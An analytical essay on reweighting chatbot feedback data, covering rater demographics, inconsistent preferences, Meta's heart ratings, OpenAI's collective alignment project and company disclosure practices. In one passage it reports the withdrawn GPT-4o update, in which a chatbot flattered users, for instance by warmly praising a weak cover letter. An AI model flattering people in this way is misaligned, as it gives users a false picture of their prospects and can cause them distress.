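Reweighting fits the third row best. It can make thumbs ratings more representative of a community's views, but it can't give the people who gave those ratings any authority, because they weren't a random sample and the company never agreed to follow their decisions.

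Coyne recommends collecting judgments separately for each quality of an answer and choosing the approach to feedback that suits each one. He would leave a chatbot's tone mostly to its designers and treat offensiveness as a question about community standards. He would ask the public whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, because he thinks the decision to withhold an answer needs democratic input even when there is a correct one.

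Coyne is least convincing on tone. He argues that designers have a right to decide how their own product talks and no moral duty to consult anyone else. But the GPT-4o episode began as a problem of tone, and OpenAI acknowledged that flattering conversations can cause distress. A chatbot that warmly praises a weak cover letter also gives its user a false idea of their chances. Collecting judgments about tone and accuracy separately would help show where the two conflict, but the company would still have to decide how much each should count, which Coyne acknowledges his proposal leaves open.

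### Objections to reweighting

One objection is that reweighting requires sensitive personal data. A company can't weight feedback by religion or disability unless it knows these things about the people giving it. But it could start with facts it already holds, such as account age, subscription plan and number of messages. It could also ask a smaller group of volunteers for more personal details and publish only group totals.

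Even voluntary questions about raters' backgrounds require care. For *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender in India, Kenya and Nigeria, researchers asked their nine raters for voluntary background information. They reported it by country team because individual details could have identified people in such small groups. Only eight raters answered, and the researchers filled in the ninth person's characteristics from their own knowledge. If a company did the same for users who didn't answer, the question would be much less voluntary.

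Companies can only reweight feedback by characteristics that were recorded about the raters. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), which tests AI safety across several languages, relied on outside companies to find raters, and the information collected about the raters varied by region. The supplier of its 15 raters in Singapore didn't record their religion, which protects their privacy but prevents the researchers from checking whether one religion dominated the group.

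A second objection is that demographic groups are crude stand-ins for values. Two women of the same age may disagree about almost everything, and Taubenfeld and colleagues found little difference between demographic groups in how people judged everyday dilemmas. A company should therefore not assume that matching its raters to a census will fix the training signal, and should first test which characteristics predict preferences in its own data.

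The objection is weaker under the authority model. Elections give every region a say even when voters in different regions want the same things. If raters are supposed to decide on the public's behalf, leaving out older people would be unfair even if it didn't change the result.

Weights also add noise, but the company can reduce it by collecting more feedback from underrepresented groups. The margin of error includes this noise but not the bias in unweighted feedback.

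The hardest objection to answer is that some ratings don't express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make up an opinion on the spot. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical answers ratings at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 cases involved no real preference and 14 involved a preference constructed in the moment.

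Reweighting can make such answers look like the considered view of a whole population. Suppose half of the everyday users have no opinion about the cover letter and choose at random, while the other half choose the blunt answer 30% of the time. Together they choose it 40% of the time, as in the original example. If specialists send 20% of messages, the weighted result is 46%. It would be 38% if the everyday users with an opinion represented all everyday users, and 43% if those without one had zero weight. The company has to decide whether people without a preference should affect the result, because reweighting doesn't settle that question.

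Discarding inconsistent raters also shifts the results. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Discarding them would probably make a company's AI stricter, but the researchers haven't shown that it would also make the reward model better. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a company couldn't correct for inconsistency by giving certain groups less weight.

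However, unweighted feedback has this problem too. The researchers also accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete answers can be easier than judging something abstract. A company could let raters say that they have no preference and show a small share of items twice. It could then reweight the judgments that seem reasonably stable and report how many it left out.

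Coyne also worries that a company could avoid responsibility for a decision by presenting it as the public's choice, even though the company selected the raters, wrote their instructions and could overrule them. Reweighting adds another hidden choice, because the company could try several targets and announce only the one that supports what it already wanted to do. It can reduce this risk by choosing the target before seeing the results and by also publishing the unweighted figure.

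### Why doing nothing also favours some people

Unweighted feedback still gives some users more influence than others. In the cover letter example, specialists respond so much more often than everyday users that each of their messages has four times as much influence on the training data. The company didn't choose this ratio, and moving the feedback button can change it.

Default settings have a similar effect. OpenAI keeps feedback from its developer Playground off for every organisation until an account owner turns it on. Organisations whose agreements prevent OpenAI from retaining their data can't turn on data sharing. There are good privacy reasons for these rules, but they leave some professional users out of the unweighted feedback.

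If a company wants strong preferences to count for more, it would do better to ask people how much they care than to rely on who responds. The best defence of unweighted feedback is that people who respond may care more, so response rates might reflect how strongly people feel, which comparisons don't record. But people also stay silent for other reasons, such as not knowing that they can leave feedback.

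Reweighting doesn't always improve feedback data. Weighting by the wrong characteristics can add noise without removing the bias, and a company that wants raters to apply its designers' judgment has no reason to weight their feedback to match the public. But a company that claims to serve all its users should at least compare the users who leave feedback with those who don't. If the two groups differ in ways that affect their preferences, unweighted feedback will favour some users over others, even though the company never decided that it should.

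### What companies have said and done

Han and colleagues at Meta argue that AI training should aim to serve the people who use the AI rather than to satisfy a rater. They say the usual method assumes that expert raters represent a product's users, and that this assumption "breaks down" when the product reaches a massive scale.

This is a good argument for asking users, but Meta's hearts came from the small share of answers that people chose to mark. The researchers preferred hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day answers that a new user marked with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The researchers describe hearts as a practical proxy and don't claim to measure users' true satisfaction. The method moved part of the training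 signal from expert raters to people who leave hearts, who may not be typical users either.

After it withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This promise is about when to measure satisfaction, but it could also affect whose satisfaction counts. If the company measured satisfaction after six months, the average would exclude people who had left in frustration. To avoid this, it could follow everyone who signed up in a given month, including those who later left. OpenAI's announcement didn't define long-term satisfaction or explain how much weight it would receive.

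OpenAI has also consulted people beyond its own users. In June 2023, it agreed to consider and respond to a consultation of 1,000 demographically representative Americans. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on ways to give the public a say in AI development, describes the consultation in *AI Risk Prioritization*. Participants ranked and suggested broad priorities for making AI safe rather than choosing between answers.

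A later project, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), came closer to preference data. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to help review its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four answers to each. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

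The 80% figure is a limited measure of public support. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced its interpretation of the Model Spec. Participants also had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, roughly eight times the country's share of the world population. OpenAI acknowledges that its recruitment introduced selection bias.

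Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It said it was less likely to change higher-priority rules. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, and a group from several departments approves the final version.

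In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about the public's views but had no authority. That is reasonable as long as OpenAI doesn't present the result as the public's decision. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious, because participants judged single conversations and might not have considered risks such as large-scale political manipulation. Although the project changed the company's written rules, which can affect training in many ways, it wouldn't correct a shift in who gives everyday feedback, because each person's thumbs-up still counts as much as before.

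### What companies disclose

The major AI companies used to publish more about their raters than they do now. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed three years of public documents about six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It found demographic details about raters only in work that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic's raters all lived in the United States, 68% were White and about 80% were 45 or younger.

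Later documents are much vaguer. Anthropic says it works with several companies that recruit and manage raters. Google says it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for some of its data work, but doesn't say whether this includes preference data. Meta described how it screened people for Llama 2 and reported about 1.4 million comparisons, but didn't say how many people made them. Chalkidis last updated his review in September 2025, so it doesn't cover models released since then.

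*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. Twelve of these concern how companies acquire training data, including where their data workers live and what instructions those workers receive. xAI met none of the twelve, OpenAI one, Anthropic three, and Google and Meta four each. IBM met all twelve, so such disclosure is possible, but IBM sells mainly to businesses and may face different pressures than companies with popular chatbots do.

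Wan and colleagues' 100 criteria include whether a company summarises the main categories of user feedback, but none covers how much weight each group's feedback receives. A company could therefore get a perfect score without disclosing whose preferences it trains on. Meta disclosed some weights in its experiment with hearts, but these set the balance between hearts, helpfulness and safety, not between groups of people.

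Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies already reweight their feedback. OpenAI published group statistics about the participants in its Model Spec project, along with a dataset of their responses. It could publish similar statistics about the people who give it everyday feedback, as well as its target population and the weight each group receives, without revealing who gave which feedback.
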